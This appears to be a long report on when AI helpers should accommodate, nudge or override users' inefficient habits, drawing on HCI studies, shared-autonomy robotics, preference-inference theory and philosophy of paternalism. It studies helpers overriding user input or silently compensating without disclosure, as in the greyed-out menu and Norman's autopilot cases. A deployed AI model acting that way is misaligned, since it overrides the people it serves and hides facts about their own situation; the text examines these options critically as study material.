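# When an AI helper should fit in with a person's inefficient habits and when it should correct them

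## What counts as an inefficient habit, and what a helper can do about it

People have some habits that serve them less well than another method they could use. A colleague or relative may notice and say something. Machines can now detect such patterns too. A software assistant logs which commands a person uses, a robot tracks how the person beside it moves, and a pill dispenser records when its lid opens. In this report, a helper is any assistant, robot or device that acts with or for a person and can observe how that person works. It can fit in with an inefficient habit or try to change it, gently or otherwise. Researchers in human-computer interaction, assistive robotics, medicine and moral philosophy have studied which it should do.

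An office worker might open a menu every time she saves or exports a file, although a keyboard shortcut, or hotkey, would be faster. The file comes out the same, but she loses a second or two each time.

*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a man with limited use of his arms who is clearing a table with a robot arm, which he steers by joystick. He heads for the bottle on the left, but the one on the right would be the better choice, perhaps because the left bottle is too heavy for the arm or because the robot's estimate of the left bottle's position is less certain. The paper uses this example to discuss shared autonomy, which combines a person's input with a machine's own planning to control the machine.

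Another example is a patient whose doctor has prescribed one pill for the morning and one for the evening. The patient takes the morning pill with breakfast but misses the evening pill several times a week.

### Habits, slips and preferences

In everyday speech, a habit is something a person does often and without much thought. Psychologists usually also define a habit by its causes, as De Houwer (2019) points out in *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*. The behaviour must come from repetition in a stable setting, a cue in that setting must trigger it, and the person must not be acting to achieve a result. By this stricter definition, frequency is weak evidence of a habit. *Creatures of habit* notes, in discussing clinicians' routines, that people can do something frequently without doing it out of habit.

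A helper can't easily apply the strict account because it can't see the worker's goals, only how often she opens the File menu and what was on the screen beforehand. De Houwer discusses film-goers who keep eating popcorn after it has gone stale. This looks like a pure response to a cue, but for some of them an evening at the cinema may be incomplete without popcorn, even stale popcorn, in which case eating it serves a goal. Habitual and goal-directed behaviour may also not be fully separate; *Habit degradation strategies promote faster early reductions in unhealthy snacking habit strength* describes human habit as an interplay of automatic and goal-directed processes. The workable definition for a designer is therefore based on observable behaviour: a habit is a way of doing something that a person repeats when the same situation recurs, whatever mental process produces it.

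Repetition separates a habit from a one-off error. Someone who means to click Save but clicks Print has slipped, and the result surprises her. ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), the international standard that defines usability, calls this a use error, a term that also covers failing to act. The standard avoids "user error" because that phrase implies blame, when the cause may be a mismatch between the person, the interface, the task and the surroundings. The worker with the menu habit, by contrast, gets the result she expected, but more slowly.

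The other two cases fit the word "habit" less neatly. Steering towards the left bottle once is a choice, and it becomes a habit only if the man goes left whenever he clears the table. The missed pill is an omission, and the patient may never have intended to miss a dose. The part that repeats is an arrangement that relies on someone remembering an evening dose at the end of the day. Adherence is how closely a patient's behaviour matches a treatment plan agreed with a clinician, and the review *Medication nonadherence* classes both missed and mistimed doses as "implementation" nonadherence.

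A considered preference can be hard to tell from a habit by watching what someone does. A person has a considered preference if they have weighed the alternative and would choose the same way again. Suppose two workers use the mouse instead of a keyboard shortcut, and their click logs look the same. One tried the shortcut and went back to the mouse because stretching for the keys hurts her wrist, so she has a preference. The other has a habit, because he never learned that the shortcut exists.

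### Inefficient by which aim, and whose

Calling a habit inefficient also requires knowing which aim it falls short of and whose aim that is, and no log contains this information.

ISO defines efficiency as the resources used in relation to the results achieved, and lists time, human effort, costs and materials as typical resources. This ratio has no meaning until someone decides which resources and results to count. In Econlib's article on efficiency, the economist Paul Heyne argues that every process is perfectly efficient in strictly physical terms, because what comes out always equals what went in. An engineer who rates one machine above another counts only the useful work, and deciding what is useful is a value judgement.

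The menu is worse if we measure seconds per command, but it may well be better if we measure memory effort, because it displays the commands the worker would otherwise have to recall. The left bottle is harder to grip reliably, but perhaps it stands near the edge of the table and the man wants to move it before it falls. Skipping the evening pill is bad for the patient's health. If the pill leaves him too drowsy to enjoy the one hour he has with his family, though, skipping it on some evenings serves another of his aims.

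Heyne next asks whose valuations count and how to weigh them against each other. In a market, the resource goes to whoever will pay most for it. A helper can't decide that way, and several parties usually have a stake in what it does. The worker's employer wants more documents per hour, and the patient's doctor wants better test results. In the robot case, Nikolaidis and colleagues settle the question by assuming that the robot knows the best goal for the task. That is a fair way to isolate the problem of how a robot should handle disagreement, but a robot in somebody's kitchen isn't guaranteed to know the best goal.

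Inefficiency is usually judged against the person's own aims, which makes it a criticism the person could accept. By that standard, an inefficient habit is a repeated way of doing something that serves those aims less well than an available alternative, once all drawbacks are counted, including the trouble of learning the alternative and the annoyance of hearing about it. ISO distinguishes a goal, which is an intended outcome, from a task, which is a particular means of reaching it. An inefficient habit is a fault in the means. If a worker would rather produce fewer reports than her employer wants, that isn't an inefficient habit, because she and her employer have different goals.

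### Five responses, from the gentlest to the most forceful

A helper that detects what looks like an inefficient habit can respond in five ways, which differ in how hard they push against what the person would otherwise do. The menu case can illustrate all five, and real designs exist for most of them. In *Strategies for Accelerating On-line Learning of Hotkeys*, Grossman, Dragicevic and Balakrishnan (2007) built a series of menus, some deliberately annoying, to explore how much disruption users would accept.

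To *accommodate* a habit is to fit the helper's actions to it and leave it unchanged. An ordinary menu accommodates the habit of selecting commands with the pointer. It shows the hotkey to the right of the command, but users commonly ignore it because the pointer is already on the command they want by the time they could read the hotkey.

*Silent compensation* means repairing the effects of the habit without telling the person. None of the Grossman menus works this way. Suppose, though, that the software has a record of the worker exporting a file at the end of each day. It could start preparing the export in the background as soon as her pointer moves towards the menu. She would still take the slow route, but the export would finish sooner and she wouldn't know why.

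To *suggest* is to tell the person about a better way without changing their options or the time and effort each one takes. Two of the designs do this while still running the command the person clicked. In one, the menu closes after the click, but the hotkey stays on the screen for a moment and slowly fades. In the other, a recorded voice speaks the command and its hotkey.

A *nudge* changes defaults, order or salience so that one choice becomes likelier while the others stay open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* quotes the best-known definition, from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, on which a nudge alters behaviour predictably without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. The menu design closest to a nudge replaces a command's name with its hotkey when the pointer hovers over it, which puts the shortcut where the user is looking. Sunstein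 also counts reminders, warnings and GPS directions as nudges, which would make every suggestion a nudge. A designer has reason to separate the two, because a suggestion works by giving the person information to act on, whereas a nudge can work on someone who never notices it.

A helper *overrides* a person when it carries out its own choice against the person's input or blocks the person's usual method. Here the menu greys out every command. Clicking a command only makes its hotkey flash, so the worker must press the keys to save her file.

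One design falls between a nudge and an override. When someone clicks a menu command, the cursor disappears and a small progress bar, with the hotkey beside it, runs for two seconds before the command takes effect. This leaves every option open, so it isn't an override. But it makes the menu slower to use, and a nudge isn't supposed to add a significant burden. Whether two seconds is significant depends on the person, since someone who uses the menu two hundred times a day would spend nearly seven minutes waiting.

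How easily a helper can override someone depends on who controls the machinery. The worker facing a greyed-out menu can still save her file with the keys, but in shared autonomy the joystick only sends a request to the robot, which controls all the movement. Nikolaidis and colleagues observe that a robot built solely to maximise task performance would therefore always go for the right-hand bottle and ignore the joystick. To make the robot less likely to override the user, they add a penalty for disagreeing with the user to the score that it maximises.

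Silent compensation needs particular care, because to the person it looks just like accommodation. In both, the machine does as she asks and volunteers nothing, but silent compensation leaves her missing a fact about her own situation. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, gives examples from aviation. In one, fuel was streaming off a wing, and the autopilot turned the control wheel to hold the aircraft level against the growing imbalance. Neither pilot noticed the wheel until the second officer saw the reading drop on a tank he wasn't drawing from and spoke up. By then the imbalance was about 2,000 pounds. In another, a 747 slowly lost power in one engine. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and the aircraft dived 31,500 feet before it recovered. Norman compares the autopilot with a human first officer flying by hand, who would probably have mentioned having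 to correct more and more.

Compensating for a problem hides it, whether the problem is a leaking tank or an inefficient habit, though the office worker is in no danger of a dive. If her exports get faster and she doesn't know why, she has less reason to learn the shortcut, and she finds out that she was relying on help only when she uses a different computer.

Public health has a precedent for ranking responses by how forceful they are. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Responding to public health threats*, a 2022 guide for decision-makers, sets out a ladder that runs from doing nothing, through monitoring, information, easier access and social defaults, to restricting choice and finally removing it. The guide notes that doing nothing "is still an active choice", which also applies to a designer who leaves the menu habit alone.

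A more forceful intervention is not always worse, however. *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) criticises the Council's 2007 ladder for assuming that people have the most autonomy when nobody intervenes. It proposes a two-sided ladder on which an intervention can increase autonomy as well as reduce it. Telling the worker about a shortcut she had never heard of gives her a new choice. Silently compensating for her habit puts less pressure on her but leaves her less informed.

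A designer can also have the helper move from one response to another. *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (2025) describes a robot that places objects alongside a person and adjusts its plan to where the person puts things. The robot asks for a different move only when the person departs from what the task requires more often than a set threshold, a number between 0 and 1. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) proposes that conversational assistants escalate from a nudge to an open challenge and, where the stakes are higher, to stronger suggestions, rather than only comply or refuse.

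### What the choice depends on

The right response depends on four considerations, which can conflict. The person's say over their own affairs favours leaving the habit alone, or at most mentioning the alternative, even when the helper is correct. The larger the gain in time, health or whatever else the person cares about, the stronger the case for pressing harder. The effect on the person's skill can favour either response, since a push may teach a better method, while steady help may let an existing ability fade. The effect on others also matters, because a habit can burden people who never chose it, such as a colleague waiting for a file or a relative sitting up with a patient.

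A designer or evaluator meets these considerations through a series of decisions, and an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Is the habit a mistake at all, or does it reflect a preference or a constraint that the helper cannot see?
2. If it is a mistake, may the helper interfere, given that interfering with a person's choice without consent and for that person's own good is paternalism?
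3. Would the change repay what it costs the person, and which kind of prompt would bring it about?
4. If the person resists, how long should the helper insist before it gives way?
5. What does the help do, over months of repetition, to the person's ability to manage without it?

Missed medicines raise all five decisions at once, and so do assistants that talk with people and remember what they said.

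## Telling an inefficient habit from a preference or a hidden constraint

Repeatedly using a slow procedure doesn't reliably show that an experienced person prefers it, even if she has had years to find a better one. Studies of skilled computer users have found that many people settle on a slow procedure early and never weigh it against another. But a procedure that looks slow isn't always an error. Some take no extra time, and others make up for a difficulty that the observer can't see.

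### Why experienced people keep slow procedures

People would get more done in the long run if they spent some time learning how their software works, but they rarely do, and their skill levels off well below what the software allows. In *Paradox of the Active User* (1987), which gave this puzzle its name, John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson traced it to two tendencies. The first is a focus on production. People open a program to finish a letter or a budget, so time spent exploring it feels like time taken from the work. The second is assimilation, where people understand a new tool through the tools they already know. Someone who learned on a typewriter may centre a heading in a word processor by pressing the space bar. Because the heading ends up in the middle, nothing prompts her to look for the centring command.

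A worker may know that hotkeys exist but keep putting off learning them because she has a report due at five, and usually another the next day. Another worker may centre headings with the space bar because she doesn't know there is a better way. Their logs could look equally inefficient, even though only the second worker lacks information.

Experience alone doesn't reliably fix either problem. In a 2000 paper on complex programs, such as architects' drawing software, Bhavnani and John describe the hope that people who could do simple tasks quickly would refine their skills with experience. Long-term and workplace studies had not supported that hope. One explanation Bhavnani and John consider is that users don't know the efficient strategies, many of which use the computer's ability to repeat things. An architect can know every drawing command and still draw twenty identical windows one at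 a time, because learning each command doesn't teach the strategy of finishing one window and copying it.

In *Resolving the Paradox of the Active User* (2004), Wai-Tat Fu and Wayne Gray asked what slow procedures that persist have in common. They used three very different data sets and checked in each that the procedures people preferred were less efficient than the recommended ones. These people weren't beginners, since according to Gray and Veksler's *The Acquisition and Asymmetric Transfer of Interactive Routines* (2005), they had 20 and 40 hours of practice on one system and two years on another.

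The preferred procedures tended to be general and well practised, so people could apply them in many situations, and to consist of small steps that each changed something on the screen straight away. Suppose someone wants to turn twenty headings blue. She can select and colour each heading, or redefine the heading style once. Colouring by hand works on any text in almost any program, and after each heading she can see that the step worked and where to go next. Redefining the style is quicker, but she has to plan it and find the right dialogue box before anything turns blue. Fu and Gray concluded that people lean towards the path that needs the least thought at each step, even though it often takes more effort overall.

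The slow procedure therefore usually has some benefit, even if only early warning of mistakes, and a comparison of speed alone misses it. In the textbook chapter *Rationality*, Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025) describe the general pattern as satisficing, which means settling on an option that is good enough and not looking for a better one. One of their examples is a user who looks for a command in a drop-down menu instead of learning Ctrl-C. What counts as good enough depends on a reference point, such as a previous experience, so a worker who came from an even slower program may see nothing wrong with the menu.

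### Small costs and the routines they produce

Fu and Gray's explanation fits their wider account of how people choose among ways of doing routine things. *Soft constraints in interactive behavior* (Gray and Fu, 2004) distinguishes hard constraints from soft ones. Hard constraints determine which sequences of actions a machine allows. For example, a cash machine pays out only after the customer inserts a card. Soft constraints make some of the allowed sequences more likely than others. A person can check a phone number again before dialling, but if the number is in another window, she may trust her memory instead.

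Gray and Fu tested this with a simulated video recorder. Participants programmed it to record shows, and the details of each show were on the same screen. One group could read the details at a glance. Another had to move the mouse and click a grey box to uncover each item, which Gray and Fu estimated would take about 1.3 seconds. A third group also had to click boxes, but had memorised the details beforehand. When looking took slightly more effort than remembering, people relied on memory, even though this led to more errors.

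In *The Soft Constraints Hypothesis*, Gray, Sims and colleagues (2006) propose that, among routines lasting between a third of a second and three seconds, people select whichever brings the expected benefit in the least time, usually without deliberating. The constraint is soft because training or a deliberate decision can override it. The account also predicts lasting inefficiency wherever the quickest next step isn't part of the quickest overall method. For a worker who would need two seconds to recall a hotkey, opening the menu may well be the quickest next step every time, even though she loses hours over a year by doing it.

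Researchers disagree about whether people choose methods that save time or methods that spare their memory. Dana Ballard and colleagues had participants copy a pattern of coloured blocks. The participants usually looked at the pattern twice for each block, once for its colour and once for its position. This took 3 seconds, whereas remembering both from a single look took 1.5. Ballard's group concluded that people will take extra time to spare their memory. Gray and colleagues object that participants used the faster method only towards the end of each pattern, when repeated looking may already have fixed it in memory. The 1.5 seconds may therefore leave out the time that learning took. Gray's group ran three experiments and built a computer model that minimises time, and both support the time account. If some people do put memory first, they won't see a helper's faster method as an improvement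 when it is harder to remember.

### Methods that look wrong and cost nothing

A small inconvenience can also lead people into a routine that they keep after the original reason for it is gone. Gray and Veksler asked 32 students to program a simulated DVD recorder. The students had to enter the hour, the tens of minutes and the minutes separately for each show's start and end times. The start-time buttons were in one row and the end-time buttons were in the row below. Half of the students had to push another button above a column before the buttons in that column would work.

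Students without these column buttons mostly worked along the rows and finished the start time before setting the end time, which is how people normally think of times. Students with the buttons worked down the columns, setting the start hour and then the end hour, because this saved presses. After four shows, half of each group switched to the other version of the recorder.

The students who met column buttons for the first time dropped their old routine almost at once. They averaged 2.9 column-wise moves out of 4 on the first show after the change, and 3.8 by the fourth. They also took as long as the students who had started with column buttons had taken in the first half. This is a small example of the performance dip, the temporary loss of speed after switching to an unfamiliar method. The students who lost the column buttons kept working down the columns, although they no longer had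 a reason to.

Those students were as fast as the students who had worked along the rows throughout, although they jumped back and forth between the start time and the end time. To a helper with a log of their clicks, this would look like an inefficient habit, because the log would show no reason for it. Gray and Veksler's explanation is that a little practice had removed the mental difficulty of splitting up the times, and without the extra buttons the old routine became easier still. With only eight students in each group, the experiment could have missed a small difference in speed, but it gives a helper no grounds for correcting anyone.

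Feit, Weir and Oulasvirta, in *How We Type* (2016), used motion capture to compare people who had taken a touch-typing course with people who had taught themselves. In a transcription task, self-taught typists could match the speed of touch typists, even with fewer fingers. The best predictors of speed were pressing a given letter with the same finger each time, preparing the next keystrokes in advance and keeping the hands fairly still. A helper that judged people by the ten-finger method taught in courses would flag anyone who typed with four, even if they were just as fast.

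The self-taught typists did look at the keyboard more, which could slow them down when they need to watch the screen while editing. But a helper trying to speed up someone's typing should look for letters she presses with a different finger each time, rather than correct the number of fingers she uses.

### What choices alone can't reveal

Perhaps a helper could skip these complications and work out what a person wants from her choices. Researchers who build machines to learn preferences often start with a formula for noisy choice. It assumes that people usually pick the option that is worth more to them but sometimes lapse at random:

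P(a) ∝ exp(β · U(a))

Here P(a) is the probability that the person picks option a, U(a) is what the option is worth to her, and β is how reliably she picks the better one. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always taking the best option. With only two routes, the ratio of the probabilities depends on the difference in worth:

P(slow) / P(fast) = exp(β · [U(slow) − U(fast)])

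Suppose a worker takes the slow route 95 times in 100 out of habit. The ratio is 95/5 = 19, so the formula with β = 1 implies that she strongly prefers the slow route, valuing it ln 19, or about 2.9, more than the fast one.

The size of that preference depends on β, which nobody has measured. The difference falls to about 1.5 with β = 2 and rises to about 5.9 with β = 0.5, but the estimate favors the slow route for any positive β. More data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't show whether the worker prefers the slow route at all. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2.0 to 3.8 with 100 choices, and from 2.7 to 3.2 with 1,000 choices in the same proportion.

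Suppose instead that she prefers the fast route, which is worth 2 more to her than the slow one when it is open. She mistakenly thinks there is a 90% chance that it is closed, and finding it closed would leave her 3.5 worse off than taking the slow one. The expected advantage of the fast route is 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 3.5 = −2.95, and with β = 1 the formula again predicts that she takes the slow route 95 times in 100. Her log would look the same as before, even though she would now be glad to hear that the fast route is open.

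The five exceptions may help if the helper knows when they happened, which a count of 95 and 5 doesn't show. A worker who tries the fast route, finds it open and keeps using it was probably misinformed, while one who tries it and goes back to the slow route probably has some other reason.

The formula goes wrong here because it treats every departure from the best option as a random lapse, but real mistakes often follow a pattern. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built such patterns into a model of imaginary diners who walk through a small grid of streets to find lunch. A diner can have false beliefs about which restaurants are open. She can also find nearby treats especially tempting because she divides the value of a reward at delay d by 1 + kd. With k = 1 and the delay in days, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, which feels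 like $55, but $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days. The program calculates how probable each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases is, given the path the diner took.

A diner takes a long route to a vegetarian café. She may be avoiding a doughnut shop on the direct route because she knows it would tempt her, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop that she wrongly thought was open. The model built by Evans and colleagues gives weight to both explanations. When they asked people to explain single trips like this one in their own words, false beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation, as they did in the model. This is a reason for a helper to consider missing information before it suspects weakness of will.

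In another example, a diner eats doughnuts twice and goes to the vegetarian café once. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, although a simple count favours doughnuts, because the café trip included a detour that makes sense as a way to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% (with a margin of error of seven points) also thought she preferred the café. Both figures are close to 50%. The diner is also imaginary, so nobody could check the answer with her. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than other people's judgement as a priority for later work. Still, the example shows that the option someone chooses less often can be the one she prefers.

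Richer models don't entirely remove the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function, which gives the worth of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour, with all the person's biases and blind spots. An observer sees only the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. Their proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is.

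For a worker who always saves her file through the menu, at least four explanations fit every click:

- She wants to save the file with little effort and doesn't know the hotkey.
- She wants nothing at all, and opens the menu regardless.
- She values opening the menu for its own sake and acts perfectly on that value.
- She hates opening the menu and always does the opposite of what she wants.

Most people would dismiss the last three as silly, but Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, doesn't exclude them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the worker's behaviour. The silly ones need little more than that, since "she values whatever she does" takes only a short extra instruction. The sensible explanation also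 has to specify what she knows and how strong each of her biases is, so it is probably longer.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't even settle whether she likes or dislikes the menu. If all her values are reversed and her planner pursues the opposite of those values, her behaviour stays the same and the explanation is about as long as before. In the noisy-choice formula, this corresponds to making β negative. With β = −1, the 95 slow trips imply that the slow route is worth 2.9 less to her than the alternative.

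The silly explanations are provably close to the shortest possible in any reasonable programming language, but the claim that the sensible one is longer is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with qualitative arguments, for example, that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently. Their result also concerns an observer who assumes nothing about people except that simple explanations are likelier, and a designer can assume more. People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign of what they call normative assumptions, which people share but didn't learn from observation.

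"People don't usually open menus for pleasure" is one such assumption, and a helper could hardly work without it. A designer should still write it down as an assumption, because no amount of click data alone can test it.

### What a log of clicks leaves out

Systems that search logs for inefficient habits have to distinguish them from preferences and hidden constraints. In *Behavioral Petri Net Mining and Automated Analysis for Human-Computer Interaction Recommendations*, Theis and Darabi (2019) describe a system that detects inefficient sequences of actions across several Windows programs and recommends better ones. They asked five people to combine revenue and expense figures from two files into a short text file, 15 times each. A logging program recorded between 15,000 and 30,000 small events per person.

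The analysis needed more runs than five people could provide, so Theis and Darabi used the recordings to build a simulator with settings such as hotkey use and mouse precision. They generated 825 runs for each of five simulated users. An algorithm condensed each user's runs into a Petri net, a diagram of the possible states of a task and the actions that lead from one to the next. The system then replayed an optimal run through the diagram, noted where the user's sequences differed from the optimal run, and ranked the differences by how much time they added.

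One simulated user reached a folder by typing "summary" and pressing Enter. The system recommended double-clicking instead, which it estimated would save 8.1 seconds. Another user kept closing Notepad between steps, which the system estimated added nearly 40 seconds.

These tests show that the method can find departures that its designers built into the simulation. Theis and Darabi didn't give the recommendations to real workers. The method also requires at least one known optimal way to do the task. For the tests, Theis and Darabi produced it by setting the simulator to the best possible values, so they had decided what counted as a mistake before the analysis began.

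The log records keystrokes, clicks, rough mouse positions and window changes, but omits which letters people type to protect their privacy. It doesn't record what a person is trying to achieve, what she knows or what she can physically do. Theis and Darabi define the best way of working as the one with the greatest effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction, but no entry in the log measures satisfaction. Someone who keeps closing Notepad might have an inefficient habit, or she might work in a shared office and not want colleagues to read the company's figures over her shoulder.

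Another simulated user was slow and imprecise with the mouse but already followed the recommended sequences, so the system had no better sequence to offer. This user took 674 milliseconds between actions, compared with 328 in the optimal run, and about 210 seconds for the whole task instead of 66. Theis and Darabi suggest using measurements of speed and precision to recommend specialised training. That may be good advice for an employee who has had little practice with a mouse, but it would be useless and possibly hurtful to one with a tremor.

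### When the habit answers to a disability

Wobbrock and colleagues, in *Ability-Based Design* (2011), propose that designers fit the system to what a person can do, and that when someone performs poorly, they change the system rather than the user. SUPPLE, a program by Krzysztof Gajos and colleagues, does this by measuring how well a person can point, drag and click, and generating an interface to match. People with motor impairments worked faster and made fewer errors with these interfaces than with standard ones.

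An odd routine may be a clue to what a person finds hard. Double-clicking requires holding the pointer still and pressing twice quickly. A man with a tremor may have found that typing "summary" is the only way he can reliably open the folder on the first attempt. Typing is faster for him once he counts the failed double-clicks, and a recommendation to double-click would bring back the problem he had solved.

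The man who steers a robot arm by joystick could be in a similar position. He might always head for the left-hand bottle because his hand pushes the joystick left more easily than right, but the robot might infer that he prefers that bottle or has misjudged which one is easier to grip. Making the joystick more sensitive to rightward pushes would address the difficulty, whereas going along with his choice or arguing about bottles would not. With that change, he might choose the other bottle himself.

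### Tests a helper can apply

A helper can't be sure from a record of someone's actions why she does them, so it needs other evidence before it treats a habit as a mistake. It can get some of that evidence without disturbing her.

The designer should be able to say which of the person's own aims the habit serves poorly, and what reason there is to think she has that aim. Theis and Darabi's system measures time, and they intend it for supervisors who want employees to work more efficiently. An employee may also want to save time, but her supervisor's wish isn't evidence that she does.

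**Count the hidden costs.** Hornbæk and colleagues give a worked example from web search. Longer queries bring better results, so a helper that judged queries by their results would always advise people to type more. But each extra word takes time and adds less than the one before. If W is the number of words, c the cost of typing one word, and k and a are constants that fit the benefit to real data, then the payoff is

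k · log_a(W + 1) − c · W

and the best length is W = k / (c · ln a) − 1. For k = 10, the payoff peaks at around one to four words, which agrees well with the queries people really type. Their short queries look lazy only to someone who leaves out the typing. In other settings the hidden cost could be memory effort, pain, the risk of an error or the loss of privacy.

The helper should check whether the person knows the alternative. If a log shows that she has used a hotkey before, she knows it exists. If she has never used it, she may still have read about it and decided against it. She may also know a command without recognizing when it would be useful, as when an architect can copy a shape but draws every window from scratch.

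**A helper could check whether the habit changes when the effort changes.** The search formula predicts that someone whose best query is two words long should move to five if dictation halves the effort of each word. If she does, her short queries came from the effort of typing. She'll probably stay at two if she likes short queries for their own sake.

A lack of change is harder to interpret. Gray and Veksler's students kept their column routine after its cause had gone because it still worked well, but a person who hasn't noticed that another method has become easier will also carry on as before. A helper shouldn't make someone's usual method harder just to see what happens, because that already pushes her to change. It can learn the same thing without interfering by watching what she does after a software update, with a new keyboard or while working on another computer.

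The helper can ask the person, who may know about the sore wrist, the curious colleagues or the old rumour that a shortcut deletes the formatting. But her answers may be wrong. If people select small routines without deliberating, as Gray and Fu hold, she may not know why she uses the menu and may invent a reason. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of the questions can change how people describe their values.

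A helper should ask about facts before motives. It can ask a person whether she knows that Ctrl-S saves the file and whether anything makes those keys awkward to press, and she can probably answer both questions accurately. Her response may also give an early hint of how willing she is to change. She should be able to say that her way works better for her without disclosing a medical condition, and the helper should store that answer so that it doesn't ask again.

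## Deciding whether the helper may interfere at all

Suppose a helper has asked the worker about her menu habit, and she has no sore wrist or other reason for it. She knows the hotkey would be faster and says she would like to save the time. Her habit is then a mistake by her own standards. But people are normally free to make mistakes with their own time, so a helper that is right about the hotkey isn't obviously entitled to do anything about her habit.

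Philosophers treat whether a helper may interfere as a question about paternalism. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerald Dworkin defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy without her consent and only for her own good.

Telling the worker about the hotkey isn't paternalism, because it takes nothing away from her. Greying out her menu meets all three conditions for paternalism. Dworkin counts it as interference to withhold information that someone has a right to, so whether silent compensation qualifies depends on whether she has a right to know that the software is making up for her habit. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call nudges paternalistic because a nudge aims at the person's good, but Dworkin thinks "benevolence" would describe that aim just as well.

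Most of the philosophers in this debate had governments in mind, which can fine or imprison people. A helper has less power, and its user can often switch it off. But it may be there all day, and a man with limited use of his arms may have no way to lift a bottle without the robot's arm.

### Mill's case for leaving people alone

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that an adult's conduct is his own business as long as it concerns nobody else. Other people may try to persuade him, keep away from him, or press advice on him even when he hasn't asked for it. Mill would therefore let a helper bring up the hotkey unprompted but not take the menu away.

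Mill thought the strongest argument against public interference in private conduct was that it would probably be misplaced, because ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong in general or wrong for a particular person. A designer who writes one rule for a million users has to rely on them too. A helper that has watched one worker for two years has a much fuller record of her clicks than she does, but the clicks don't show why she works that way.

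Mill also expected coercion to backfire, because people with any independence of character would rebel and make a show of doing the opposite.

Mill's argument also applies to measures short of a ban. He held that a tax meant only to make alcohol harder to get differs from prohibition only in degree. The same objection would apply to the hotkey menu that made people wait two seconds after each click, because the wait is a small penalty for using the menu.

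Mill did allow some force. If someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, the bystander should only warn him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think. That last exception could permit force against most habits, because people carry them out while absorbed in something else.

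### Interfering only when the choice isn't voluntary

Joel Feinberg developed the bridge exception into a full position in *Harm to Self* (1986). On his view, usually called soft paternalism, others may step in when a harmful choice isn't voluntary enough, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. If the man at the bridge speaks only Japanese and nobody can warn him, a bystander may hold him until someone can. If he turns out to know about the danger and still wants to cross, the bystander has to let him go.

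The philosopher Richard Arneson, a critic of this view, explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005) what it counts as making a choice less voluntary. A choice is less voluntary if someone forces it, if it rests on a factual mistake or bad reasoning, if the person is too upset to think clearly, or if she hasn't considered it carefully. A man who shakes white poison on his dinner, thinking it is salt, hasn't voluntarily chosen to eat poison.

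Most habits fall well short of this standard, since hardly anyone deliberates before opening a menu. But Feinberg asks only that a choice be voluntary *enough*, and how much is enough depends on how serious and irreversible the harm would be. A habit that wastes two seconds needs very little deliberation, whereas taking a second dose of a dangerous drug needs a lot. So a person's absent-mindedness doesn't always justify interfering.

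Feinberg bases his view on ownership. He wrote that a life someone rashly puts at risk "belongs to him and to no one else". But he was writing about criminal law, and he accepted that a government could tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking. As Arneson notes, Feinberg doesn't seem to commit himself on whether one private individual may act paternalistically towards another, so applying his view to a helper extends it.

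Arneson doubts that voluntariness can matter so much. Someone who races his car down a foggy road on impulse may be acting entirely in character and may endorse being that kind of person. People can also make careful, informed choices that all end in disaster.

The two disagree most clearly about a law that makes hikers wear bright red in the hunting season. Feinberg can defend it as protection for hikers who haven't thought about the danger. Arneson thinks the law is sensible simply because it stops people from getting shot, even if everyone knows the risk, hikers without red clothing carry insurance for their injuries, and hunters feel no guilt about accidents. Anyone who agrees with him has gone beyond soft paternalism. If you think the informed hikers should be free to wear brown, you have a reason to let a helper inform people and then stop.

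### Correcting the means and leaving the ends

Some philosophers care less about how voluntary a choice is than about whether the interference targets a person's means or her ends. Dworkin calls someone a weak paternalist if they would interfere with the means a person chooses when those means are likely to defeat her own ends. This paternalism is weak because it respects her ends, but it can still involve force. A weak paternalist may make her wear a seat belt if she really prefers safety to convenience, but only a strong paternalist would make her wear a motorcycle helmet if she would rather feel the wind in her hair than be safer.

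Limiting interference to how people pursue their goals seems to suit inefficient habits, which are faults in the means. Thaler and Sunstein accept this limit and also reject force. They want nudges to leave people better off "as judged by themselves". They add that designers can't avoid arranging options in some way. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and a program has to list some command first, so the designer may as well choose the arrangement that helps people do what they want.

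The economist Robert Sugden asks which of a person's judgements is supposed to count. Sugden (2017) argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of their phrase, and that their book would have been less persuasive if they had kept to one. They often write as if each person had true preferences hidden behind lapses of attention and self-control. Sugden objects that nobody can independently find out what these preferences are, so nobody can show that a choice departs from them.

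The problem is worst when the arrangement itself shapes the preference. *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'* (Sunstein, 2017), a reply to Sugden, gives the example of Mary, whose employer automatically enrols her in a cheap, basic health plan. She is happy with it, but she would have been happy with a more expensive, more generous plan if her employer had enrolled her in that instead. Asking her afterwards therefore can't show which plan the employer should have picked.

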